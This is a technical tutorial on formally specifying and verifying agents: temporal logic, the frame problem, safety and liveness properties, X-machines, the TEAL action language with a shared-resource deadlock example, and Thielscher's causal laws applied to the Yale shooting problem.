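# Specifying and verifying agent behaviour with temporal action languages and X-machines

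## What it means to specify an agent and to verify it

Formal specification means describing a system, and the properties it should have, in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning. Formal verification means proving that the description has those properties. Engineers use both when a malfunction could injure people, as in medical, nuclear and space systems. Researchers have also applied them to agents, which are programs or robots that act in an environment, often one that changes as they act.

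An engineer can describe an agent by how its actions affect the world or by how it responds to inputs. In an action language, the engineer writes down what each action changes, what it leaves alone and when it can happen. The engineer can use this description to check, for example, whether two users can get stuck, each holding what the other needs. TEAL, the Temporal Executable Action Language, is an action language for worlds that also change by themselves. An X-machine specifies how the agent responds to each input, given what it has in memory, such as what happens if a nurse presses "charge" when the charge is already at its maximum.

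According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), Arthur Prior introduced the modern logic of time around 1960, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed the version most popular in computer science. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes formulated the frame problem in 1969. Samuel Eilenberg introduced the X-machine in 1974, and Mike Holcombe proposed it as a basis for specification in 1988.

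### States, transitions and fluents

A state is everything a model records about one moment. *Agents in Proactive Environments*, the paper in which Gabbay, Nossum and Thielscher set out TEAL, gives the example of a shared computer. Two users compete for two resources, and each user needs both at once. The operating system may take either resource for maintenance at any time.

A fluent is a statement about the world whose truth can change over time, such as "user 1 has resource 1". Three possible holders and two resources make six such fluents. Leaving actions aside, a state is the set of fluents that are true, and any fluent not in the set is false. Six fluents allow 64 sets, but only 16 of them are possible situations, because each resource is either free or held by exactly one of the three holders.

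Fluents differ in how long they last. A light stays on until somebody flicks the switch or the bulb burns out, so "the light is on" is an inert fluent. The sound of a doorbell is transient. In the model, it lasts one time step and then disappears without anybody ending it. Actions are transient too, though their effects usually persist.

A transition is a step from one state to the next. For example, when user 1 takes resource 1, the system goes from a state where the resource is free to one where user 1 has it. The states and transitions together make a transition system. Eleftherakis and Kefalas, in *Model Checking X-Machines*, write it as a triple ⟨W, R, π⟩. W is the set of states, R is the set of pairs (s, s′) such that the system can go from s to s′, and π assigns true or false to each statement in each state. A path is a sequence of states, normally infinite, that follows the transitions.

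A finite state machine is a transition system with finitely many states whose arrows are labelled with inputs. Eleftherakis and Kefalas describe the controller of a medical X-ray beamer, which has three states (ready, charging and beaming) and three buttons (charge, beam and reset). Each press of the charge button adds 10 mV, and the machine may beam only when the charge has reached a preset maximum, say 30 mV. A plain finite state machine can store the voltage only in its states, so "charging at 10" and "charging at 20" must be different states, and each further quantity multiplies the number of states. An X-machine keeps the three states and stores the voltage in a memory. Its arrows are labelled with functions that read the input and the memory and return an output and a new memory.

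### The frame problem

Most actions leave most of the world unchanged, which is surprisingly awkward to express in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. In classical logic, it follows that A is in the garden but not that A is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

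The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which are formulas that list non-effects ("moving an object leaves its colour as it was"). With M actions and N properties, that takes almost M × N axioms, which is a lot even for the small shared-computer example. If all three parties can take and drop both resources, and each user can also finish the task, there are 14 actions and 6 fluents, hence 84 pairs of action and fluent. Only 16 of those pairs are effects, so the engineer would have to write 68 frame axioms in addition to the 14 rules that describe effects.

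We want a single default instead, the law of inertia, under which a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions (somebody may move the object into a pot of paint) and adding a premise in classical logic can never remove a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can invalidate old conclusions. Naive versions failed even on the Yale shooting problem, a simple example about a gun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". TEAL builds the solution into its definition of the next state, where the rules list changes and every inert fluent outside the list keeps its value.

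Assuming inertia by default can still give wrong results. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the spoon in the cup moves too, but inertia alone would imply that the spoon stays in the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a deeper objection, about vocabulary. If we call every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, then switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle, and it is false that most things stay the same. Inertia is therefore reasonable only for well-chosen fluents, and the engineer has to choose them.

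For agents, the more pressing problem is that the environment can change on its own. Much earlier work assumed that it changes only when the agent acts, but a bank deposit earns interest whether or not its owner does anything. Gabbay and colleagues call this kind of environment proactive. Inertia still holds there in a weaker form, in which a fluent keeps its value until the agent or the environment changes it.

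### Statements about time

A fluent concerns one moment. Requirements on agents mostly concern many moments, and temporal logic supplies operators for them.

| Operator | Symbol | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| next ("tomorrow") | X p | p holds in the following state | user 1 takes a free resource, and next user 1 has it |
| previous ("yesterday") | Y p | p held in the state just before | resource 1 was free a step ago |
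| always | G p | p holds now and in every later state | no resource ever has two holders |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or in some later state | user 1 eventually has both resources |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | user 2 waits until resource 2 is free |

The order of the operators matters. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a track with positions 0, 1 and 2. If the carriage keeps circling through 0, 1 and 2 in that order, "always eventually at position 2" is true because the carriage keeps coming back, but "eventually always at position 2" is false because it never stays there.

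That was a single path, but the system could usually take many, depending on which robot pushes harder, so a requirement has to specify which paths it covers. The path quantifier A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path". From position 0, EF(position 1) is true because the carriage can get there. AF(position 1) is false because the robots may hold each other at a standstill forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the version Pnueli proposed, has no path quantifiers, and engineers normally read its formulas as covering every path of the system. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a path quantifier before each temporal operator, as in EF and AF.

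A typical requirement combines several operators. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the formula G(Sent → (¬MarkedSent U AckReturned)) to state that whenever a message is sent, an acknowledgement eventually returns, and the message is not marked "sent" before it does.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. In the lift example from *An introduction to model checking*, "the lift never leaves the range of legal floors" is a safety property and "every request is eventually served" is a liveness property.

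Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of acceptable executions. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite prefix σᵢ that no continuation β can extend to an execution σᵢβ in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α can be extended by some continuation β to an execution αβ in P.

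The definitions cover all sequences of states, including those the system cannot produce. Suppose user 1 holds resource 1, user 2 holds resource 2, and neither can release its resource. Then user 1 will never finish, but "user 1 eventually finishes" is still a liveness property, which this system violates.

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. The message example has a safety part (no marking before the acknowledgement) and a liveness part (the acknowledgement comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be all executions except those in S but outside P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation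 in L. All its continuations would then lie in S and outside P, so removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S.

The distinction between safety and liveness properties matters to anyone monitoring a running agent. Lamport (2019) points out in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that an execution that violates a safety property does so at a definite step. No finite record can refute a liveness property such as "x eventually equals 3", because x may still equal 3 later. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten steps", makes it a safety property, because by the tenth step x has either equalled 3 or missed the deadline.

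### Validation, verification and testing

Eleftherakis and Kefalas trace unsafe systems to misleading requirements, errors in the specification and errors in the implementation. A different activity catches each.

Validation is the check that the specification is the right one. If a hospital asks for a maximum of 30 mV and 30 mV turns out to harm patients, the model and the program can both be flawless and the machine is still dangerous. No proof helps here, because the proof would start from the wrong requirement. What does help is showing the model to people who know the job. Eleftherakis, Kefalas and Kehris, in *A methodology for developing component-based agent systems focusing on component quality*, run an X-machine model in an animator, a program that simulates it, so that domain experts can spot where the developers misunderstood them. (They call this "informal verification" in one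 place and "informal validation" in another, so the words need some watching.)

Verifying a model means checking that it has a required property, for instance that the charge never exceeds the maximum. A model checker does this automatically by searching all reachable states. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which the engineer can use to find the error.

Testing checks whether the program matches the model. The tester presses charge, reset and charge again, and compares the program's outputs with the model's. Ordinarily, tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain. The X-machine testing method can provide that proof if both the specification and the program meet certain conditions.

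### Open and closed systems

In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper define a closed system as one whose own state completely determines its behaviour. An open system's behaviour depends on its interaction with an environment. A program that sorts a fixed list is closed. In *Module Checking for Uncertain Agents*, Jamroga and Murano give these examples of open systems: a cash machine with its customers, a steel factory that depends on fluctuating iron supplies, and a Mars explorer that adapts to the weather.

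Whether a system is treated as closed or open can change whether it satisfies a property. Jamroga and Murano's coffee machine serves black or white coffee on request. Treated as closed, it satisfies "on some path, the machine eventually serves white coffee". But the customers partly determine which path is taken. Module checking, the counterpart of model checking for open systems, requires the property to hold however the environment restricts its own choices. The property then fails, because if customers never order white coffee, the machine serves it on none of the remaining paths.

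"On all paths, always p" is more robust. Restricting the environment's options removes paths and adds none, so if p always held on every path, it still does. The property can still fail if the environment does something the model omits, so a guarantee about an open system depends on explicit assumptions about its environment.

### The order of work

For a single X-machine agent, Eleftherakis and colleagues write the model, animate it, model-check it, test the program against it, and then connect the agent to others. With an action language, someone must first describe the world in which the agent acts. An open environment adds two steps at the end.

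1. Describe the actions and the environment. What does each action change, and what can change without it?
2. Model the agent. How does it respond to each input, given what it remembers?
3. Check the model. Does it have the required safety and liveness properties?
4. Test the implementation. Does the program behave as the model does?
5. State the assumptions. What must the surroundings do, or refrain from doing, for the guarantee to hold?
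6. Monitor the running agent. Has it just violated a stated property?

Validation is best done on the description and the model, while changes are still easy to make. In practice engineers repeat these steps, returning to the model when they find a counterexample and to the code when a test fails. Because the tests are derived from the model, anyone who corrects the model after testing has to derive them again.

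## Writing rules for agents in a changing environment with TEAL

At a 1995 workshop, Gabbay and Nossum presented a language of temporal rules under the title *A temporal executable agent language*. With Thielscher, they published a short account of TEAL in 1997 and the full one in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 1999. They wanted to drop a common assumption in formal work on actions, which they describe as a world that pauses whenever the agent decides not to act. In Sandewall's 1994 book *Features and Fluents*, for instance, if the agent does nothing, time advances by one step and everything keeps its value.

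The interest-bearing account mentioned earlier breaks the assumption because interest and the owner's transactions change the balance at unrelated times. The interest rate depends on the bank, the size of the deposit, inflation and ultimately the world economy. An engineer could try to model everyone who influences the rate as another agent, but that model would never be finished. In TEAL, the engineer writes rules for the actions that matter and allows the environment to change the same fluents independently.

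### From fluents to rules

The engineer lists the fluents, marks each as inert or transient, names the actions, writes a rule for each action and adds constraints, in that order. Gabbay and colleagues give no rules for the bank account, but a small version is easy to sketch.

TEAL's fluents are either true or false, so the balance needs one fluent per amount, such as "balance is 1,000" and "balance is 1,250". All of these are inert. Deciding whether to mark a fluent as inert or transient can take some judgement. For example, a stairway light with a time switch is better marked as inert, even though it goes off by itself, because it stays on for many steps. The time switch is then treated as part of the environment, which turns the light off.

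Actions are transient fluents that somebody can make true for one step. For example, the account owner can perform make_deposit(250), and the bank can perform add_interest(10). The formula exec(a) means that somebody carries out action a now. Some actions are available only to the environment. No agent can set off a flash of lightning, for instance, although an agent can put up a lightning rod to influence its effects.

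The rule for the deposit is then:

balance is 1,000 ∧ exec(make_deposit(250)) → X(balance is 1,250) ∧ X¬(balance is 1,000)

The second effect is easy to forget. Without it, inertia would preserve the old balance and the account would have two.

"The account never has two balances" is therefore a sensible constraint, and it also catches a subtler mistake. Suppose the bank adds interest of 10 in the same step as the owner deposits 250. The deposit rule makes the new balance 1,250 and the interest rule makes it 1,010, but the correct balance is 1,260. Each rule is right when its action happens alone. The constraint reveals the conflict, but to get the correct balance the engineer has to describe the combined effect of the two actions, which the causal laws underlying TEAL allow.

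### When a rule can run

An action rule has the form

conditions ∧ exec(a) → effects

Each condition is a formula Yⁱc, meaning that c was true i steps ago, and each effect is a formula Xʲe, meaning that e will be true j steps from now. Both c and e are literals (fluents or negated fluents). The formal definition requires i to be at least 1, but the rules in the 1999 article's main example test the present, so i can be 0.

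A rule is eligible at time t if every one of its conditions holds, that is, if each c was true at time t − i. An eligible rule may still fail to run, because of a constraint or because of another rule with contrary effects. Gabbay and colleagues define two ways in which a constraint ψ can get in the way:

- ψ blocks the rule at time t if ψ → ¬exec(a) holds at t.
- ψ conflicts with the rule if ψ → ¬e holds at t + j, for some effect e that is due at that time.

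The sensible reading of these arrows is that ψ, together with the other facts at that time, rules out the action or the effect. In classical logic, an implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if the arrows were read literally, a false constraint would block every action.

The bank account illustrates both cases. "Nobody deposits money into a frozen account" is about the action of depositing, so it blocks the deposit rule while the account is frozen. "The account never has two balances" mentions no action and can only conflict with the effects of actions.

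### Separating the past from the future

Requirements usually have to be rewritten as conditions about the past and effects in the future. For example, "user 1 will finish some day, and at no time before that day will the resource have been under maintenance" refers to a future day and to all times before it, including those before now. We can split this requirement into three parts: the resource has never been under maintenance, it is not under maintenance now, and from now on it stays out of maintenance until user 1 finishes. An agent can look up the first two and only has to bring about the third.

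Hodkinson and Reynolds, in *Separation*, use a formula of this kind as their example. Let q stand for "user 1 finishes", r for "the resource is not under maintenance", and H r for "r was true at every earlier time". In the notation of the table of temporal operators above, the equivalence is

XF(q ∧ H r) ↔ H r ∧ r ∧ X(r U q)

A formula is pure past if its truth at any time depends only on what was true earlier. Pure present and pure future formulas are defined similarly. A formula is separated if it combines pure formulas using only "and", "or" and "not". Gabbay proved that when time runs in steps from a first moment, as it does in TEAL, every formula built from "until" and its past counterpart "since" is equivalent to a separated one.

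Once a formula is separated, it can be put into conditional form using only ordinary logic. The formula is first rewritten as a conjunction of clauses, each of which is a disjunction of pure formulas. Negating the past formulas in each clause and moving them to the left of an arrow then gives a rule of the form "if this was so, then that must come about". In *The Declarative Past and Imperative Future*, Gabbay (1989) proposed running such formulas as programs that check the past part and then make the future part true.

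TEAL relies on this result for the claim that a large class of temporal formulas can be written as action rules. The class is limited because the effects in an action rule are literals with fixed delays. "Until user 1 finishes" has no fixed delay, so it cannot be an effect. Gabbay and colleagues treat formulas outside the class as constraints.

Hodkinson and Reynolds warn that separating a formula can make it vastly longer, with growth that probably exceeds any fixed-height tower of exponentials. Writing the rules in separated form from the start avoids this problem. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, builds this form into the grammar of a logic for monitoring autonomous systems, where every rule pairs a past condition with a future requirement. The monitor checks the condition against what the system has done so far. If the condition holds, the monitor tests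 the requirement on each future predicted by the system's controller and rejects the predictions that violate it. These rules have the same form as Gabbay's, but they filter predictions, whereas in TEAL the rules determine what happens next.

### Two users and an operating system

The main example in the 1999 article is the shared computer introduced earlier, with users u1 and u2, an operating system os, and resources r1 and r2. The six fluents of the form "u1 has r1" are all inert. Let free(r) abbreviate the statement that none of the three has r. The rules are:

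- (T1) free(r1) ∧ exec(u1 takes r1) → X(u1 has r1)
- (T2) free(r2) ∧ exec(u1 takes r2) → X(u1 has r2)
- (T3) free(r1) ∧ exec(u2 takes r1) → X(u2 has r1)
- (T4) free(r2) ∧ exec(u2 takes r2) → X(u2 has r2)
- (T5) u1 has r1 ∧ u1 has r2 ∧ exec(u1 succeeds) → X¬(u1 has r1) ∧ X¬(u1 has r2)
- (T6) u2 has r1 ∧ u2 has r2 ∧ exec(u2 succeeds) → X¬(u2 has r1) ∧ X¬(u2 has r2)

A user who has both resources can finish the task, which releases both. Under these six rules, a user cannot release a resource any other way. The list has no rules for the operating system, but Gabbay and colleagues assume that such rules exist and that nobody can inspect them.

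Six constraints make access exclusive, one for each fluent. The first is:

(C1) u1 has r1 → ¬(u2 has r1) ∧ ¬(os has r1)

C2 is the same constraint for r2. C3 and C4 ensure that when u2 has r1 or r2, nothing else holds it, and C5 and C6 do the same for the operating system.

Strictly, C5 and C6 are redundant, since the first four constraints already exclude every pair of holders.

T1 to T4 already require the resource to be free, but the constraints are still needed when two parties try to take the same resource in the same step. If both users try to take r1 at time 1, when it is free, T1 and T3 are both eligible. Running both would give r1 two holders at time 2, which C1 forbids. The engineer cannot see or change the operating system's rules, so the constraint that "the operating system never seizes a resource that a user has" is an assumption about the environment.

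Exclusive access leaves 16 possible situations, and in two of them the users are stuck:

(DL) (u1 has r1 ∧ u2 has r2) ∨ (u1 has r2 ∧ u2 has r1)

Each user needs the resource that the other has. T5, T6 and the rules for taking a resource are not eligible, so neither user can ever succeed. Gabbay and colleagues consider this a form of livelock rather than deadlock, because the operating system and other computations may carry on as usual.

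To prevent it, they add the negation of DL as one more constraint:

(C7) (u1 has r1 → ¬(u2 has r2)) ∧ (u1 has r2 → ¬(u2 has r1))

Suppose u1 has r1 and u2 tries to take r2. T4 is eligible because r2 is free. But u1 will still have r1 in the next step, so C7 rules out "u2 has r2" in that step. T4 therefore conflicts with C7, and u2 has to wait. If instead u1 takes r1 and u2 takes r2 in the first step, neither action violates C7 alone, but together they do. C7 does not determine which user should go first, so the engineer also needs a way to resolve conflicts. It also does not guarantee that any user finishes, since the operating system might keep a resource for ever.

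### A run of fourteen steps

If the operating system stays out of the way, the two users can finish one after the other in six steps. Gabbay and colleagues then let it take r2 for maintenance in the middle of the run. For this they give the operating system a "take" action that works as in T1 to T4, and they add a rule for dropping a resource:

(DR) u has r ∧ exec(u drops r) → X¬(u has r)

Each row of the table shows the actions at one time step and who has each resource at that step. The effects of those actions appear one step later.

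| Time | Action | r1 | r2 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 takes r1 | free | free | T1 |
| 2 | u1 takes r2 | u1 | free | T2 |
| 3 | u1 succeeds | u1 | u1 | T5 |
| 4 | u2 takes r1; os takes r2 | free | free | T3; the operating system's own rule |
| 5–11 | none | u2 | os | none |
| 12 | os drops r2 | u2 | os | DR |
| 13 | u2 takes r2 | u2 | free | T4 |
| 14 | u2 succeeds | u2 | u2 | T6 |
| 15 | none | free | free | none |

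At time 4 two parties act at once without conflict because they take different resources. Nobody acts for the next seven steps, and inertia keeps r1 with u2 and r2 with the operating system. If u2 had tried to take r2 at time 7, T4 would not have been eligible and no resource would have been transferred. The second user succeeds at time 14, eight steps later than in the undisturbed run.

Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. The article describes the maintenance as lasting from time 4 to time 12, the times of the two actions, but the fluent "os has r2" is true from time 5 to time 12.

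The rule DR also makes it possible to break the deadlock, because it applies to any holder, including users. A stuck user could now drop its resource and let the other go ahead. The argument that neither user can ever succeed from a state satisfying DL is therefore valid for T1 to T6 but fails once users can apply DR. Adding a rule can invalidate conclusions drawn from earlier rules, so engineers have to recheck them after every change.

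### Running the rules on a temporal database

Executing a TEAL specification amounts to filling in a table with a row for each fluent and a column for each time, starting with time 1 and continuing without end. To execute T1 at time 1, the interpreter looks in column 1 for the three fluents about who has r1. All three are false, so it enters exec(u1 takes r1) as true in column 1 and "u1 has r1" as true in column 2. In general, at time t, it looks up a condition Yⁱc in column t − i and enters an effect Xʲe in column t + j. Afterwards, the exec rows show who did what and when.

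Effects with long delays can conflict. Suppose a single rule turns the stairway light on one step after someone presses the switch and off ten steps after the press. If someone presses the switch at time 1, the interpreter enters "off" in column 11. If someone presses it again at time 10, the interpreter must also enter "on" in column 11. Gabbay and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees consistent updates. They treat conflicts between rules separately, in the part of their theory that allows several possible next states.

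The definition of TEAL leaves much to the implementor, including the choice of database and how a program explores the alternatives when several eligible rules compete. The program could try one rule and backtrack if that leads to trouble, or fork and follow several at once. Gabbay and colleagues expect the choice between these to depend mainly on how many independent processors are available.

Backtracking is also limited when the agent acts in the real world, because a robot that has dropped a glass cannot undo the action. Fisher (2006), in *METATEM*, describes the same limit for programs that exchange messages, which cannot backtrack past the point where they broadcast a message.

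### MetateM and the question of who controls what

MetateM, the subject of Fisher's survey, is an older language for running temporal formulas as programs. Barringer, Fisher, Gabbay, Gough and Owens published it in 1989, and Gabbay and colleagues consider TEAL broadly part of the same family. In both languages, rules specify what must become true based on what has been true.

MetateM permits more on the right of the arrow than TEAL, whose action rules allow neither "eventually" nor "either ... or". Fisher's example is a car with three rules. At the start it is not moving. If it receives the message "go", it will eventually move. If it is moving and receives "go", then in the next step it either overheats or runs out of fuel. The MetateM interpreter handles "eventually" by keeping a list of everything it still has to make true, and it handles "or" by choosing an alternative and backtracking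 if the choice fails. If it always attempts the oldest outstanding item first, it produces a run that satisfies the rules whenever such a run exists.

More importantly, MetateM and TEAL differ in who controls the fluents. In a MetateM program, each fluent is controlled either by the program or by its environment. In the car example, the environment controls "go". The car controls "overheat" and "empty", which it announces to others, and "moving", which is internal and which only the car can make true or false. TEAL instead assumes that the agent and the environment control the same fluents, or at least overlapping sets of them.

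TEAL suits the bank balance because both the owner's deposits and the bank's interest change it. An engineer could describe the balance in MetateM by adding a third program, the account, which alone sets the balance and receives deposits and interest as messages. But someone would then have to write the account's rules and, for the shared computer, an allocator that takes requests from the users and the operating system. TEAL is more convenient when another party changes the fluents directly and that party's rules are unknown. However, an agent in TEAL cannot be sure, as it can in MetateM, that a fluent it has set will keep its value, because another party may change it right afterwards.

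### Getting the rules written

Following T1 takes little training, but writing a complete set of such rules is harder. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, point out that people who know a field often lack expertise in formal languages, and that information gets lost when they explain the field to a formal-language expert. Their method, genRTEC, uses a language model to turn plain descriptions into rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus, another executable language with inertia built in.

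The user first gives the model the grammar of the language and some worked examples, then a list of agent and environment actions, and then a description of one fluent at a time. One test case was a debate in which two agents take turns to claim, concede, retract or deny a proposition. An external clock ends each turn, so the turn changes without any action by the debaters. genRTEC turned a one-paragraph description of what a claim does into four rules identical to those written by hand.

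In the debate, an agent's commitments depend on whether a move was objectionable, which depends on whether it was proper, which depends in turn on the agent's commitments. Whichever fluent the user describes first therefore refers to one that has not been described yet, and models tended to respond with inconsistent rules. Warning them that some definitions would come later solved this problem.

Kouvaras and colleagues tested the method on protocols for debating, voting and trading and on four other applications, including ship monitoring and clinical guidelines. They report high accuracy, measured by how closely the generated rules' results matched those of hand-written rules. A new project has no hand-written rules to compare with, so somebody who knows the field still has to check the output, for example by tracing a short scenario step by step, as in the table above.

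## Working out what a TEAL specification implies

Tracing a scenario by hand shows what happens on one run. To work out what must be true on every run that fits the known facts, an engineer needs the rules to have a meaning that does not depend on a particular interpreter. Gabbay and colleagues define that meaning by translating TEAL into what they call the Logic of Proactive Environments. It is essentially the logic that Thielscher published in 1995 as *The Logic of Dynamic Systems*, and Gabbay and colleagues still used that name in their 1997 account.

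### Causal laws and the next state

A state is again the set of fluents that are true, but it now includes the actions that somebody is carrying out at that moment. A causal law has the form

c : ⟨i⁻, i⁺, t⁺⟩

The condition c is a set of fluents, and the law is applicable in every state that contains all of them. Conditions can also contain negated fluents or be any other formula about the current state. The other three sets are the law's effects on the next state. The inert fluents in i⁻ become false, while the inert fluents in i⁺ and the transient fluents in t⁺ become true. Transient fluents don't need a set that makes them false, because they disappear after one step.

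If the laws in a set L take effect in state s, the next state is

Trans(L, s) = ((s \ I⁻) \ Fₜ) ∪ I⁺ ∪ T⁺

where I⁻, I⁺ and T⁺ combine the i⁻, i⁺ and t⁺ of all the laws in L, and Fₜ is the set of all transient fluents. In words: start with the current state, delete the inert fluents that some law makes false, delete every transient fluent, and then add whatever the laws make true. An inert fluent that no law touches simply stays in the set.

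The standard example is the Yale shooting problem, in a version with a turkey. The inert fluents are "alive" and "loaded". The transient ones are "bang", "bullet" and the two actions, "load" and "shoot". A constraint forbids loading and shooting in the same step. The laws are:

- (Y1) {load} : ⟨∅, {loaded}, ∅⟩
- (Y2) {shoot, loaded} : ⟨{loaded}, ∅, {bang, bullet}⟩
- (Y3) {bullet, alive} : ⟨{alive}, ∅, ∅⟩

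Suppose the turkey is alive and the gun is empty. Somebody loads the gun, waits for a step and shoots.

| Time | True fluents | Applicable law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | alive, load | Y1 |
| 2 | alive, loaded | none |
| 3 | alive, loaded, shoot | Y2 |
| 4 | alive, bang, bullet | Y3 |
| 5 | none | none |

At time 3, for instance, Trans deletes "loaded" because of Y2, deletes "shoot" because it is transient, and adds "bang" and "bullet". The turkey survives until time 5 because the bullet takes a step to arrive. The logic handles delayed effects in general this way, with the action starting an event and a separate law specifying the event's consequences. The laws also combine without further work. If the gun is reloaded and fired again while the first bullet is in the air, Y2 and Y3 both apply, and in the next state the turkey is dead and another bullet is flying. Indirect effects that must occur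 within the same step, such as the spoon moving with its cup, require an extension that Thielscher developed elsewhere.

Earlier logics had trouble with the sequence of loading, waiting and shooting. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, expressed inertia by assuming no more exceptions to it than necessary. In the expected story, the only exception is that the victim stops being alive when shot. In another story, the only exception is that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, so the victim survives. Neither set of exceptions includes the other, so both stories are consistent with the logic, and it does not follow that the victim dies. In Thielscher's logic, "loaded" becomes false only if an applicable law removes it, and no such law applies at time 2.

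### Developments

Let Φ(s) be the successor of state s. For now, this is Trans applied to all the laws applicable in s. Given an initial state s₀ and a sequence σ = [a₁, …, aₙ] of sets of actions, a development is the infinite sequence of states with

- s₁ = s₀ ∪ a₁
- sᵢ₊₁ = Φ(sᵢ) ∪ aᵢ₊₁ for 1 ≤ i < n
- sᵢ₊₁ = Φ(sᵢ) for i ≥ n

No time passes between s₀ and s₁. The state s₁ is the initial state with the first set of actions added, so a bang in s₀ is still there in s₁. A state is consistent if it satisfies all the constraints. Φ maps consistent states to consistent states, and if adding actions produces an inconsistent state, the development does not exist.

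Any of the sets aᵢ can be empty, and the world still moves to its next state. It may also keep changing after the last action. For example, with two transient fluents and the laws {tick} : ⟨∅, ∅, {tock}⟩ and {tock} : ⟨∅, ∅, {tick}⟩, a single tick makes the two fluents alternate forever.

The environment can therefore act in two ways. It can act through laws such as Y3, which have no action in their condition and apply by themselves. It can also have actions of its own, such as "os takes r2" on the shared computer, which appear in σ next to those of the users. Anything else the environment might do is missing from every development, and inertia rules it out. Our conclusions about the shared computer therefore hold only if the operating system changes resources by taking and dropping them as the engineer supposed.

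### Prediction, planning and explanation

An observation [i]ψ means that the formula ψ is true at time i. A development is a model of a set of observations if every observation in the set holds in it. The set entails a further observation if that observation holds in all of the set's models. These two definitions let Gabbay and colleagues treat three common tasks as versions of the same problem.

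In prediction, we know the initial state and exactly which actions occur and when. If every state has only one successor, only one development fits this information, and we compute it. For the shared computer, that development matches the fourteen-step run traced earlier.

In planning, we know the initial state and have a goal g. We look for a time n and a development in which g holds at n. The actions in that development are the plan. Thielscher points out that the goal can also be spread over several times, such as one condition at time 5 and another at time 9.

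This definition of a plan is too permissive for a proactive environment. Suppose user 2 has resource 1, the operating system has resource 2, and the goal is for user 2 to have both. User 2 reaches the goal quickly if the operating system drops resource 2 and user 2 takes it, but user 2 cannot make the operating system drop it. The definition requires only that some course of events reach the goal, as EF does in temporal logic, whereas a user needs actions that reach it whatever the operating system does.

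Explanation, or postdiction, infers earlier facts from later ones. *Explicit and Implicit Indeterminism* (Bornscheuer and Thielscher, 1997) uses a variant called the Stanford Murder Mystery, in which the turkey is alive at the start, somebody waits and then shoots, and the turkey is dead. The gun must have been loaded at the start, because shooting an empty gun would not kill the turkey and waiting does not load the gun.

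The actions can be unknown as well. Suppose we observe only that the turkey is alive with no bullet in the air at time 1, and dead at time 3. Y3 is the only law that makes "alive" false. It could not apply at time 1, because there was no bullet, so it applied at time 2. Only Y2 produces bullets, so Y2 applied at time 1. The observations therefore entail [1](shoot ∧ loaded).

A referee asked Thielscher whether we should also assume that as few actions as possible took place, and Thielscher rejected this as a general rule. If the gun is empty at first and loaded some time later, somebody loaded it at least once, but somebody may equally have loaded and fired it several times. Without this assumption, a further observation can only eliminate developments, so it never forces us to withdraw a conclusion. Adding a rule can force us to withdraw one, as the rule for dropping a resource did with the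 argument about deadlock.

### Translating action rules into causal laws

A causal law connects one state with the next, but an action rule can refer to conditions several steps back and effects several steps ahead. The translation handles these longer spans by adding transient fluents as flags, each of which records how far the rule has progressed.

Take a car park where a driver inserts a card and then presses a button. If the machine read the card one step ago and the driver presses the button now, the barrier is open in the next step and the receipt is printed the step after:

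Y(card read) ∧ exec(press) → X(barrier open) ∧ XX(receipt printed)

This becomes three causal laws with two flags, f₋₁ and f₁:

- (P1) {card read} : ⟨∅, ∅, {f₋₁}⟩
- (P2) {f₋₁, exec(press)} : ⟨∅, {barrier open}, {f₁}⟩
- (P3) {f₁} : ⟨∅, {receipt printed}, ∅⟩

If the machine reads the card at time 1, f₋₁ is true at time 2. Pressing the button at time 2 opens the barrier at time 3 and sets f₁, which leads to the receipt at time 4. If the driver does nothing at time 2, f₋₁ becomes false again, as transient fluents do, and pressing the button at time 3 has no effect.

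In general, let nα be the number of steps the rule looks back and nω the number it looks ahead. The translation needs nα + nω − 1 flags. Gabbay and colleagues state that it produces nα + nω + 1 causal laws, which would be four here, but the correct number is nα + nω. Their list contains nα laws for the past conditions, one for the action and nω − 1 for the later effects, and their explanation after the list counts the laws the same way. Rule T1 for the shared computer looks no steps back and one ahead, and they translate it into a single law, which matches the corrected count.

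### More specific laws

Two actions together sometimes have a different effect from each alone. A glass of water stands on a table. Lifting the left side spills the water, and so does lifting the right side, but lifting both sides at once does not. The obvious laws are:

- (L1) {lift left} : ⟨∅, ∅, {water spills}⟩
- (L2) {lift right} : ⟨∅, ∅, {water spills}⟩
- (L3) {lift left, lift right} : ⟨∅, ∅, ∅⟩

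If somebody lifts both sides, all three are applicable, and with Trans as it stands the water spills. The logic therefore prefers more specific laws. One law is more specific than another if its condition contains everything in the other's condition and something more. Let L(s) be the set of applicable laws for which no more specific law is also applicable. The official definition of the successor is then

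Φ(s) = Trans(L(s), s)

When somebody lifts both sides, L(s) contains only L3, and the water stays in the glass. When somebody lifts only the left side, L3 is not applicable, so L1 takes effect.

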